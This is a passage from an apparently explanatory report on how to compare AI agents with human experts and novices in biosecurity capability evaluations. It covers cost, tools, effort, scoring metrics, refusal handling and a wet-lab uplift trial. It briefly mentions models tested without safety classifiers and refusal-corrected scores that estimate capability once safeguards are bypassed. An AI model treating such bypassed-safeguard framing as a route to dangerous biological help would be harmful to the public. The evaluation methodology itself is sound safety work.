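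Experts check answers more reliably than novices, but paying them leaves money for fewer runs. If an expert earning $40 an hour needs 15 minutes per answer, *v* is $10. At $2 per run, $200 then buys 16 checked runs instead of 100 unchecked ones. A novice would cost less but might not recognise the correct answer, so a high score from the best of many runs is weak evidence of what a novice could achieve with the agent.

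### When cost matters more than time

Cost matters most for people with little money and plenty of time. Someone with $500 could buy about 12 hours of expert work at $40 an hour, if they could find a willing expert, or 250 agent runs at $2 each. They may be able to wait months for a result, so it hardly matters whether the agent takes ten minutes or ten hours. Matching cost is therefore particularly relevant to Google's threshold, which concerns "low to medium resourced actors".

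An agent can be important to people who can't afford an expert, even if it is no better than the expert. If both score 0.3 within the same time limit, a time-matched comparison shows no difference. But if the agent costs a hundredth as much, these people can now get work of the same average quality.

Cost matters much less for a well-funded team, such as the one in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. That team might have millions of dollars, and the most expensive attempt that Koch and colleagues recorded cost $525. An evaluator assessing this threat should give the agent a generous budget and test whether it can do the work at all. Limiting the budget to what one expert is paid for an afternoon could hide a capability that the team could easily afford.

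Elapsed time matters more than cost when there is a deadline. A public health laboratory responding to an outbreak may need a working design by the next morning and would pay for 50 agent runs at once to get it. The relevant comparison is then between what the agents and the available staff can each deliver overnight, even if the agents cost more.

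## Tools, information and effort on the human side

Even when an evaluator tests the right people and gives them enough time, their scores may not reflect their biological skill. Unfamiliar tools and weak motivation lower scores, while having a helpful document or using a forbidden chatbot raises them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that too low a baseline can lead a developer to overstate a model's risk.

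### Experts who had to write code

Liu and colleagues framed every ABC-Bench task as a coding problem, which suited the agents. Biologists would normally design fragments with dedicated software, and the researchers think the focus on coding may have lowered the experts' scores.

The 12 experts averaged 0.33 on fragment design. An agent that scored 0.75 beat seven of them (58%), one that scored 0.76 beat eleven (92%), and one with a perfect score also beat only eleven. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75, and one scored 1. Those five account for the group's total of about 4 points (12 × 0.33), so the other seven scored zero or very close to it. By the same reasoning, seven of the 13 experts on the synthesis screening task averaged no more than about 0.04.

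Seven experts earned almost no credit on fragment design and the other five averaged 0.80, and nobody scored near the overall average of 0.33. The seven low scores are surprising because these experts are highly trained and the task gives partial credit. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the low scores coding errors explain, and someone would have to read the submissions to find out. If coding errors explain all seven, 0.80 is a better estimate than 0.33 of how well such biologists design fragments, but not if the seven misunderstood the biology or gave up. An average of 0.80 falls within the agents' range of 0.70 to 1.00.

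### The same biology with and without code

Setting the same problem in two formats separates coding from biology more directly. *Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) introduces DISSECT, a set of nine biosecurity tasks for agents. It includes pairs of tasks with identical scientific content, only one of which requires code.

The researchers compared several leading models on two pairs of tests, one in molecular biology and one in biosecurity reasoning. Each pair had a version with code tools and a version without. Some models scored near the top of the range without code and near the bottom with it, and the models' ranking could change between versions. Code tools sometimes lowered scores on tasks that mostly required reasoning. Some models also refused a task when they had tools and answered it when they didn't. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it concerns models only.

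The same design would work with people. In an invented example, experts and an agent attempt both versions of a task:

| Version | Experts | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With code | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Without code | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The agent knows slightly more of the relevant biology than the experts and is much better at turning it into code. An evaluator who ran only the version of the test that involves code might wrongly report that the agent was far ahead in biology.

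### Identical tools or usual tools

Giving humans and agents identical tools makes grading simple, but the comparison may still be unfair because the same tools can be much more useful to one side. For example, a Python environment suits an agent better than it suits most biologists.

Tools can also favour people. FutureHouse, which aims to automate science, published *LAB-Bench* in 2024, with 2,457 multiple-choice questions on practical research skills. People could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had none. People outscored the models almost everywhere, and FutureHouse attributed part of the gap to tools in at least four of the eight categories. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, found that web search and code execution raised models' scores considerably on several kinds of task. Tools therefore probably explain some of the human lead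 in 2024.

Liu and colleagues recommend letting people use their normal tools and workflows, even if these differ from the agent's. This is usually the better choice for a safety decision, because people planning a real project can use design software. Giving both sides the same tools is more useful for finding out why one scores higher.

The choice also depends on what the task is meant to produce. Fragment design is scored on the fragments themselves, so a program could check a list exported from design software. In the robot script task, the code is the product, so a biologist who can't write it lacks a skill the task is meant to test.

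An expert's score with design software depends on the software as well as the expert's skill. Letting experts use it is reasonable if the people in the threat scenario would have the same software. The agent should be able to use it too, since Laurent and colleagues expect purpose-built sequence tools to make models more reliable.

Many people's usual tools now include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let the people in its "human baseline" use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 and compared them with an agent running the same model. The agent scored lower than the better of two people on most tasks, but this shows what a person can add to the model, not how well people do without AI. A biology evaluator who allows usual tools should either explicitly exclude AI or call the group AI-assisted.

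### When everyone receives the key paper

Long-Form Virology was the only set of tasks on which Zhang and colleagues found no uplift from AI. Novices averaged 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it. The researchers suspect this is because they gave both groups the key published paper and two hours to study it before starting. They describe the task as closer to interpreting a paper, with or without AI, than to searching the literature.

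Giving every participant the relevant paper shrinks the uplift a study can measure. Suppose a novice must find the right paper and then apply it. With a search engine, 30% of novices find it, and with AI, 90% do. Anyone who has the paper scores 0.6 on average, and everyone else scores zero. The control group then averages 0.18 and the AI group 0.54, an uplift of 0.36. If the researchers give everyone the paper, both groups average 0.6 and the uplift is zero, although the model is as useful as before for finding the paper.

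An unusually high control score is a sign of this problem. Novices without AI scored 0.582 on this task, which is high for people with little experience of biology. They scored only 0.051 on the Virology Capabilities Test, although the formats differ too much for a direct comparison. The researchers assigned only 15 people to the task, so the result is also weak evidence that AI made no difference even with the paper.

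The novices received the paper, while the models searched for literature and consistently found something suitable. Giving novices the paper matters less if they could easily have found it themselves, but the study doesn't show whether they would have found suitable literature with a search engine.

Laurent and colleagues tested models in a way that separated finding information from using it. They asked questions about scientific figures and gave the model the figure, the whole paper, or neither. Scores were highest with the figure, lower with the paper, and lowest with neither. An uplift trial could make a similar separation by giving the key paper to a random half of each group.

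Hong and colleagues gave their novices much less information. Participants received goals without protocols and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. In the cloning task, the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but asked for the correct ones about as often. If the researchers had set out the correct materials in advance, they could not have seen either result.

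#### Different grading for people and models

Zhang and colleagues also graded people and models differently on Long-Form Virology. They accidentally omitted a required section from the novices' instructions for the last of the six parts. That section accounted for three of the ten grading criteria, so they scored people on the other seven and models on all ten.

The mistake affects comparisons between people and models, but it doesn't bias the uplift result, because both groups of novices had the same instructions and criteria. On one of the six parts, the models had three criteria in addition to the seven they shared with people. If a person and a model each meet six of the shared criteria and the model meets none of the other three, the person scores 0.86 on that part and the model scores 0.60. If the six parts count equally, the mismatch can change an overall score by at most 0.05. Refusals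 probably distort the comparison more, because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros.

### Keeping AI out

When people who are supposed to work without AI use it anyway, their scores rise. In an expert baseline, this makes the agent's lead look smaller. In an uplift trial, it makes the control group more like the AI group. If a share *s* of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, then:

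measured uplift = (1 − *s*) × true uplift

Hong and colleagues had unusually strict controls. They blocked AI tools, supplied the laptops and phones, and used software to track what participants did. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted in a survey that they had used AI at least once, and seven gave no answer. If all eleven had received the full benefit of AI, the trial would have measured about 86% of the true uplift. The real underestimate was probably much smaller, because nobody reported using AI in more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change any conclusions.

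Rules against using AI are harder to enforce in remote studies. Liu and colleagues hired experts through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and used its screenshot feature to check whether they were using AI. They also compared the experts' submissions with answers written by models. Outside biology, *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions alone and with a chatbot, prevented participants from copying the question text.

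Each method misses something:

| Method | Used by | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI on supplied devices | Hong and colleagues | AI use at home, and AI-written text on permitted websites |
| Screenshots | Liu and colleagues | A second device, and anything between screenshots |
| Comparing submissions with AI answers | Liu and colleagues | AI answers that the participant has reworked |
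| Logging calls to models on the study's platform | Zhang and colleagues | Models used anywhere else |
| Avoiding AI search summaries by using Google's "Web" tab | Zhang and colleagues | Participants who switch tabs or open a chatbot |
| Disabling copying of questions | *ChatBench* | Questions that people retype or photograph |

Disabling copying can also distort the AI group's results. *ChatBench* disabled it partly to stop people from pasting the question into the chatbot. But a real novice might do that, and it might work better than anything else they tried. Disabling copying only for the control group is therefore safer in an uplift trial.

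A control participant whose answers suddenly become long and neatly structured may have used a chatbot, though some people write that way without one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI wrote about 38 more words per response, after statistical adjustment, and used more step-by-step lists.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have used models outside the platform. They consider this unlikely for the written questions, because most of those participants were staff who worked in person for hourly pay and earned nothing extra for better answers. This pay arrangement also gave the staff little financial incentive to try hard.

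### How hard people tried

In ABC-Bench, the experts' pay depended on "reasonable effort", so they earned nothing more by improving a decent attempt. They reported using most of their five hours, which suggests that few gave up early. But time spent doesn't show how carefully they worked or whether they worked on the right things.

The experts also received no feedback on their early tasks before starting later ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that feedback would have led some experts to spend less time on background research and more on checking their work. An expert who misunderstood the grading requirements could make the same mistake on every task.

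#### Questions that people skipped

LAB-Bench includes 41 difficult questions about cloning, each of which FutureHouse expected to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. The questions took so much work that the human evaluators often did not think them worth answering. FutureHouse warned that the human score "may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists". Laurent and colleagues repeat this warning when they report that models have since passed that score. Because the evaluators skipped questions, outscoring them is weak evidence of expert skill in cloning.

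Skipped questions are easy to spot if researchers report them separately from wrong answers. Suppose an expert answers 20 of the 41 questions and gets 15 right. The expert's score is 37% if skipped questions count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded. An agent that scores 55% on all 41 is above the 37% but below the 75%. The 37% is probably too low because the expert might have solved some of the skipped questions, and the 75% may be too high because people tend to skip the hardest ones.

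#### Paid volunteers and motivated people

SecureBio notes that it is hard to simulate the conditions of a motivated human actor. Someone pursuing their own goal can choose their tools, return to a failed step for weeks and learn from each mistake, while a paid volunteer has a fixed task and fee and can stop without losing much. Expert volunteer baselines therefore probably underestimate what equally skilled but more determined people could do.

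Greater motivation could raise or lower the measured uplift. If volunteers score 0.1 without AI and 0.3 with it, the uplift is 0.2. Determined novices might reach 0.3 without AI by searching patiently and 0.4 with it, which would halve the uplift to 0.1. They might instead score only 0.15 without AI but learn to use the models well and reach 0.6 with them, which would raise the uplift to 0.45.

Hong and colleagues asked participants to rate their effort with a standard workload questionnaire. Average ratings were 5.7 in both groups in the first week, and 5.4 in the control group and 5.1 in the AI group in the last week. Unequal effort is therefore unlikely to explain why the trial found no significant uplift on its main measure, but these ratings don't show what more determined people would have achieved.

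Paying for results should increase effort. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study in which experts earn an hourly rate plus a bonus that grows with their score. A bonus also makes cheating more tempting, so it works best where researchers can supervise people closely. An evaluator could test whether motivation matters by offering the bonus to a random half of the participants. If that half scores much higher, the baseline from the other half is too low.

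### A checklist for the human side

Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer must at least state how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe their incentives, the time they typically spent on a question and any signs of poor motivation or broken rules. These checks help an evaluator collect that information and catch problems early:

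- Let people use their normal software, and test some of them with and without code if the agent has to program.
- Look at individual scores as well as the mean, and read the submissions of anyone who scored zero.
- List every document that people and agents receive, and run a small pilot to see whether the control group already scores highly.
- Compare the instructions and grading criteria for people and agents line by line before anyone starts.
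- Record how the team kept AI out, and ask participants afterwards whether they used it, with no penalty for admitting it.
- Give feedback on a practice task, and pay partly for results where supervision is good enough.
- Count skipped questions and early exits separately from wrong answers.

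## Calculating and reporting the comparison

Evaluators must decide how to express the gap between people's and agents' scores, even when both worked under fair conditions. ABC-Bench's fragment design task is a useful example because researchers have tested all four kinds of participant on it. Novices averaged 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it, experts averaged 0.33, and Claude Sonnet 4, working alone as an agent, averaged 0.96.

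The novices' scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and the experts' and agent's scores come from Liu and colleagues. Four of the six possible comparisons therefore use scores from both studies.

| Comparison | Difference | Ratio | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI and novices without | 0.61 | 4.7 | One |
| Agent and experts | 0.63 | 2.9 | One |
| Agent and novices without AI | 0.79 | 5.7 | Two |
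| Agent and novices with AI | 0.18 | 1.2 | Two |
| Novices with AI and experts | 0.45 | 2.4 | Two |
| Experts and novices without AI | 0.16 | 2.0 | Two |

### Differences, ratios and normalised scores

The uplift and the agent's lead over experts are almost equal as differences (0.61 and 0.63) but very different as ratios (4.7 and 2.9), because the novices started from a lower score. Someone who reads only the ratios could conclude that the model makes a bigger difference when it helps novices, which the differences don't show.

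Differences are usually more useful than ratios for estimating harm. If the scores were success rates, an uplift of 0.61 would mean 61 more successes in every 100 attempts. Ratios are better for rare events, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is a difference of only 0.009 but means ten times as many successes.

A ratio also depends on whether it compares credit earned or credit lost. Novices with AI earned 81% as much credit as the agent but lost more than five times as much (0.222 of the available credit, compared with 0.04 for the agent).

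Some researchers use a normalised score instead:

normalised score = (agent − experts) / (1 − experts)

A normalised score of 0 means the agent matched the experts, and 1 means it got everything right. Claude Sonnet 4's normalised score is (0.96 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.94, so it closed 94% of the gap between the experts and a perfect score. This measure helps when tests differ in difficulty. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored about twice the experts' average but closed only 28% of the gap. This comparison does not account for the experts having answered fewer questions.

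The three measures also react differently to errors in the expert baseline. The experts' mean of 0.33 has a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.59, which gives these results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| If the experts' true mean is | Difference | Ratio | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.89 | 13.7 | 0.96 |
| 0.33 | 0.63 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.90 |

The normalised score barely changes, but only because this agent is close to perfect. Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.75, and its normalised score would range from 0.73 down to 0.39. Normalised scores also become extreme when experts do very well. If experts average 0.95 and an agent averages 0.85, the agent's normalised score is −2, which makes a gap of 0.10 look much larger than it is.

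### What the experts' mean hides

Liu and colleagues' percentiles suggest that most of the experts scored near zero on fragment design, and their published standard error of 0.12 supports this. For example, seven scores of 0, four of 0.75 and one of 1 would have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by √12 gives the published standard error. If the experts had all scored fairly close to 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would have been only 0.03.

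This spread weakens one of the paper's main findings, that all the tested models outperformed the median expert. The median of 12 scores is halfway between the sixth and the seventh, and on fragment design both are near zero, so an agent could beat the median expert by earning almost any credit.

Only four of the eight models beat the average of 0.80 among the five experts who earned substantial credit. This comparison is much more demanding than one with all the experts, but it is too generous to people because it leaves out the experts' failures and keeps the agents'. If evaluators publish every expert's score, readers can make both comparisons.

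#### Expert percentiles

An agent's expert percentile is the share of tested experts whose score it exceeds. When expert scores are bunched like these, the percentile can change sharply or not at all, whatever the size of the change in score. Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.75 and is at the 58th percentile, while Qwen3.5 averaged 0.76 and is at the 92nd because it outscored four more experts. Each model's average has a standard error of 0.02, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance.

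Every score above 0.76 is at the 92nd percentile. This includes Claude Opus 4.6's perfect average on the attempts it didn't refuse, because its tie with the best expert doesn't count as a win. Counting a tie as half a win would put it at the 96th percentile, so evaluators should say how they treat ties.

The number of experts limits which percentiles are possible. Nine experts completed the robot script task, so an agent can be at the 89th percentile or the 100th, but not between them. Liu and colleagues put two models at the 90th percentile, which would be possible with ten experts, so the percentiles may include a submission that the mean leaves out.

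Percentiles can also make an unreliable agent look dependable, because they compare its average over many runs with each person's single attempt. Suppose an agent scores 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest, and every expert scores 0.4. The agent's average of 0.5 puts it at the 100th percentile, but a single run beats an expert only half the time. Claude Sonnet 4's result on the robot script may be a milder case, since its standard error of 0.14 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.44. Reporting how often a random run beats a random expert would reveal this unreliability.

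#### Partial credit and complete success

According to SecureBio, a score of 1 on fragment design means that the fragments assemble correctly, are a size that suppliers will make, and have suitable overlaps. An expert who scored 0.75 probably failed one of these checks. Some failures are more serious than others, since a fragment of the wrong size may only lead a supplier to reject the order, while fragments that don't join are useless. If only complete success counts, one of the 12 experts (8%) succeeded.

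The novices' scores may already use that strict, all-or-nothing standard. Their averages of 0.167 and 0.778 match one success in six and seven successes in nine, and six and nine add up to 15, the number of participants Zhang and colleagues list for each ABC-Bench task. However, partial credit could produce the same averages.

If the inference is right, comparing the novices' 0.167 with the experts' 0.33 mixes two ways of scoring. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the novices without AI would have succeeded more often than the experts (17% against 8%). One success in each group is far too little to show that novices are better, but the reversal shows how fragile the 0.16 gap between experts and novices is.

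#### Different instructions for experts and agents

The agent's lead over the experts comes from a single study, but the experts and agents worked from different instructions. The experts used an early version of the instructions, with more hints about the biology and the method. The agents used a later, simpler version because newer models did better with less guidance.

Experts and agents also submitted different things. An expert had to write a function that takes a target sequence and returns the fragments, while an agent received one particular sequence and submitted the finished fragments. The hints probably helped the experts and writing a general function probably made their job harder, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

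### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Zhang and colleagues summarise their whole trial by stating that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Most readers would take the statement to mean that it rose to about 21%.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A novice who is right 5% of the time has odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%. The published figure differs slightly because the 5% is rounded.

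A risk ratio divides one success rate by the other, which is what people normally mean by "times more accurate". The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the difference grows as success becomes more common. The table shows this for an odds ratio of 4.16.

| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
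| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

In fragment design, the odds ratio is much larger than the risk ratio. If we treat the novices' averages as success rates, their odds of success were 0.2 without AI and 3.5 with it. The odds ratio is 17.5 and the risk ratio is 4.7, so a summary that reported the odds ratio as a risk ratio could make the uplift look almost four times as large.

Statistical models of right and wrong answers commonly use odds, partly because multiplying the odds can never push a success rate above 100%. But an odds ratio is easier to understand when researchers convert it back into two success rates. Here, the 95% range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an increase from 5% to between 12% and 27%.

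A single overall ratio also hides how much the tasks differ. AI multiplied novices' scores by 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test, by 4.7 on fragment design and by 4.0 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but by only 0.9 on Long-Form Virology. Where AI helped most depends on the measure, since the Virology Capabilities Test has the largest of these ratios but fragment design has by far the largest difference in scores.

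### Uncertainty in small groups

Almost all the uncertainty about Claude Sonnet 4's lead comes from the experts' scores, which have a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the model's. Running the agent a thousand more times would therefore hardly narrow the lead's range of about 0.37 to 0.89.

Even this range is approximate, because the usual formula works best when scores cluster around their average, and these experts mostly scored either near zero or above 0.7. A more natural way to describe such a group is to count the experts who earned substantial credit. Five of the 12 did, or 42%, and the 95% range for that share among similar experts is 15% to 72%.

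Percentiles are just as uncertain. An agent that beats 11 of 12 experts is at the 92nd percentile of the group tested, but it could be as low as the 62nd percentile among all similar experts. An agent that beats all nine experts on the robot script could still lose to about a third of similar experts.

The uplift is also based on very few people. If one of six novices succeeded without AI and seven of nine with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that AI helped, but the 95% range for the uplift is roughly 0.10 to 0.82, so the benefit could have been modest or very large.

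### Attempts that graders drop or repair

Evaluators also have to decide how to handle attempts that went wrong for reasons other than a lack of biological skill. Liu and colleagues used different rules for humans and agents.

| What happened | What the researchers did | Whose average it tends to raise |
|---|---|---|
| An agent refused | Left the attempt out | The agent's |
| An expert submitted incomplete work | Left the submission out | The experts' |
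| An expert made a simple syntax error | Corrected it before scoring | The experts' |

Each rule is defensible, but together they make the gap harder to interpret. A program grades the agents' work as submitted, so an agent gets no help with small mistakes. The two incomplete human submissions probably matter little. Even if both had been robot scripts that scored zero, the experts' average on that task would have fallen only from 0.20 to 0.16.

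Refusals matter much more. A refusal-corrected score is an agent's average over the attempts it did not refuse. The table compares that score on fragment design with the score the same model would get if each refusal counted as zero.

| Model | Attempts refused | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
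| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to sixth among the eight models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 match the experts' score of 0.33 instead of roughly doubling it.

The refusal-corrected score is the better estimate of what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, so it suits decisions about dangerous capabilities. A score that counts refusals as zero is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Comparing scores that treat refusals differently can be misleading. For example, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on Long-Form Virology, so models' scores there are not comparable with refusal-corrected scores on ABC-Bench.

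Correcting for refusals assumes the model would have done equally well on the attempts it refused. That may be wrong if the model tends to refuse harder questions. Suppose a model would score 0.9 on the easy half of a test and 0.3 on the hard half, and refuses the whole hard half. Its corrected score is 0.9, but it would have averaged 0.6 without refusals. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test after correction, but Opus 4 had refused more than half of the test. Comparing the two models only on questions both answered would be fairer.

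Some refusals are incomplete. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench's synthesis screening task, the model fully or partly refused in 23% of attempts, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. Scoring such an answer as zero or excluding it ignores help that a user would have received. A third option is to score whatever the model submitted. SecureBio published ABC-Bench results both with refusals scored as zero and with refusals excluded, so readers can at least see how much that choice changes the results.

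Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing on fragment design, so its score of 0.96 avoids this problem.

### What the STREAM standard requires

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, three of which apply to human baselines. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, qualifications and fields | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
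| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |

The developer's own report must include all of this, even if another organisation ran the baseline and published it elsewhere. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer some other comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can hide gradual increases in ability, as can any comparison whose reference point changes over time.

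STREAM assesses how well developers report a test, not how good the test is. A report can also meet its criteria and still omit something important. For the fragment design baseline, a developer could earn full credit by reporting a mean of 0.33, a standard error of 0.12 and the testing conditions, but readers would not learn that most of the experts scored near zero. Listing all 12 experts' scores would show this in one line. McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to plot the full distribution of a model's scores but don't require it.

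#### Three developers' reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

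Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of these were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, or a statement of what results would have changed the report's conclusions.

The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests than these totals suggest. For its best-documented test, the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, while the Gemini report met only five of 19. The companies could have improved their reports by copying one another. Only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

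Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, which showed the model ahead of experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

The researchers point out that even the repaired comparison is uneven, because the experts taking the virology test had to pick out every correct statement, while Gemini had to choose a single answer, which is easier. OpenAI also used the single-answer format for o3, which scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. In the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1, and comparing o3's 59% with the experts' 22% would have exaggerated its lead.

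#### Have reports improved since?

In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have scored the 2026 reports in the same way, so it is hard to say whether that has continued.

SecureBio provided one good example in its 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5. It gave the number of runs and the uncertainty for its main results, and warned that experts had often answered only some of the questions. But SecureBio is an outside evaluator whose staff helped to write STREAM, so its report may not be typical. OpenAI's system card for the model has a section on SecureBio's evaluation, and under STREAM's rule, OpenAI would get credit only for the details it repeated there.

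*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (August 2026) notes that developers and evaluators still don't always report how much reasoning effort a model was set to use, although this can change its score. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs this new international group of evaluators with the Beijing-based Concordia AI. The group plans to produce a shared reporting template with a field for the evaluation procedure. NTI treats the baseline as part of that procedure, so the template should have a place for the human comparison.

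## Checking computer-based comparisons in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found that AI greatly improved novices' results on computer-based biology tasks. A laboratory trial can show whether that advantage remains when people must also do the physical work. The largest public trial of this kind so far is by Hong and colleagues.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. About four in five were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

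Participants worked independently for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which represents the main stages of making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

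The success rates for individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
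| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. Only nine people completed all three, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Cell culture came closest to a significant difference. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of AI would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference. Leaving out people with poor attendance can bias a comparison, because AI might affect who keeps coming, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12), which makes a large bias less likely.

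### Why a low completion rate leaves so much open

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to about 17%. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 12%.

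Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the many successes in cell culture help to estimate the effect where successes were rare. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of similar novices would complete the core sequence without AI, this range means that about 4.5% to 15.5% would complete it with AI.

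The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on these tasks. It can't exclude a doubling.

#### Slow learners count as failures

Anyone who had not finished after eight weeks counted as a failure. Suppose novices typically need 20 weeks without AI and 12 weeks with it. AI would save them eight weeks, but almost nobody in either group would finish within the trial, so the researchers would find no uplift in completion.

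Some participants had much less than eight weeks for a task. Participants could not start virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, and the RNA task opened only at session 23. They also weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. Someone working on their own project could read in the evenings and continue past eight weeks.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) estimates how long laboratory skills take to learn. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach. A novice without supervision would need weeks to learn manual techniques such as pipetting, weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol reliably and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. These estimates come from the experience of SecureBio's scientists rather than from a trial, but they suggest that many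 participants were still learning the basics when their time ran out.

### Three readings of the same trial

Completion is only one of the outcomes that Hong and colleagues measured.

| Outcome | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core sequence | No sign of a benefit |
| Time taken | Cell culture about six days sooner with AI, and no significant difference on the core sequence or other tasks | AI may speed up some work |
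| Steps reached | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps | AI probably helps people get further |

The six-day figure may partly reflect the AI group's higher success rate, because the method behind it also counts the time of people who never succeeded. Suppose everyone who succeeds in a 50-day trial does so on day 20. If 70% of one group and 55% of the other succeed, the groups average 29 and 33.5 days without success, counting 50 days for each person who never succeeds. The first group appears 4.5 days faster, although its successful members were no quicker.

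The 22 steps are also not fully independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at later steps too. To allow for this, the researchers compared how far each person got in each task and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Active Site's summary divides the work differently and counts a lead at 16 of 17 steps, rather than 21 of 22.

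Final success is the most relevant outcome for a threshold about whether novices can create a threat. Progress through the steps is more useful as an early warning, since people who get further may finish if they have more time or a better model. But it is of little use if everyone stops at the same obstacle. In molecular cloning, the AI group led at every step except the last, where it was slightly behind.

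### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows median forecasts for the core sequence, and the last column divides one median by the other.

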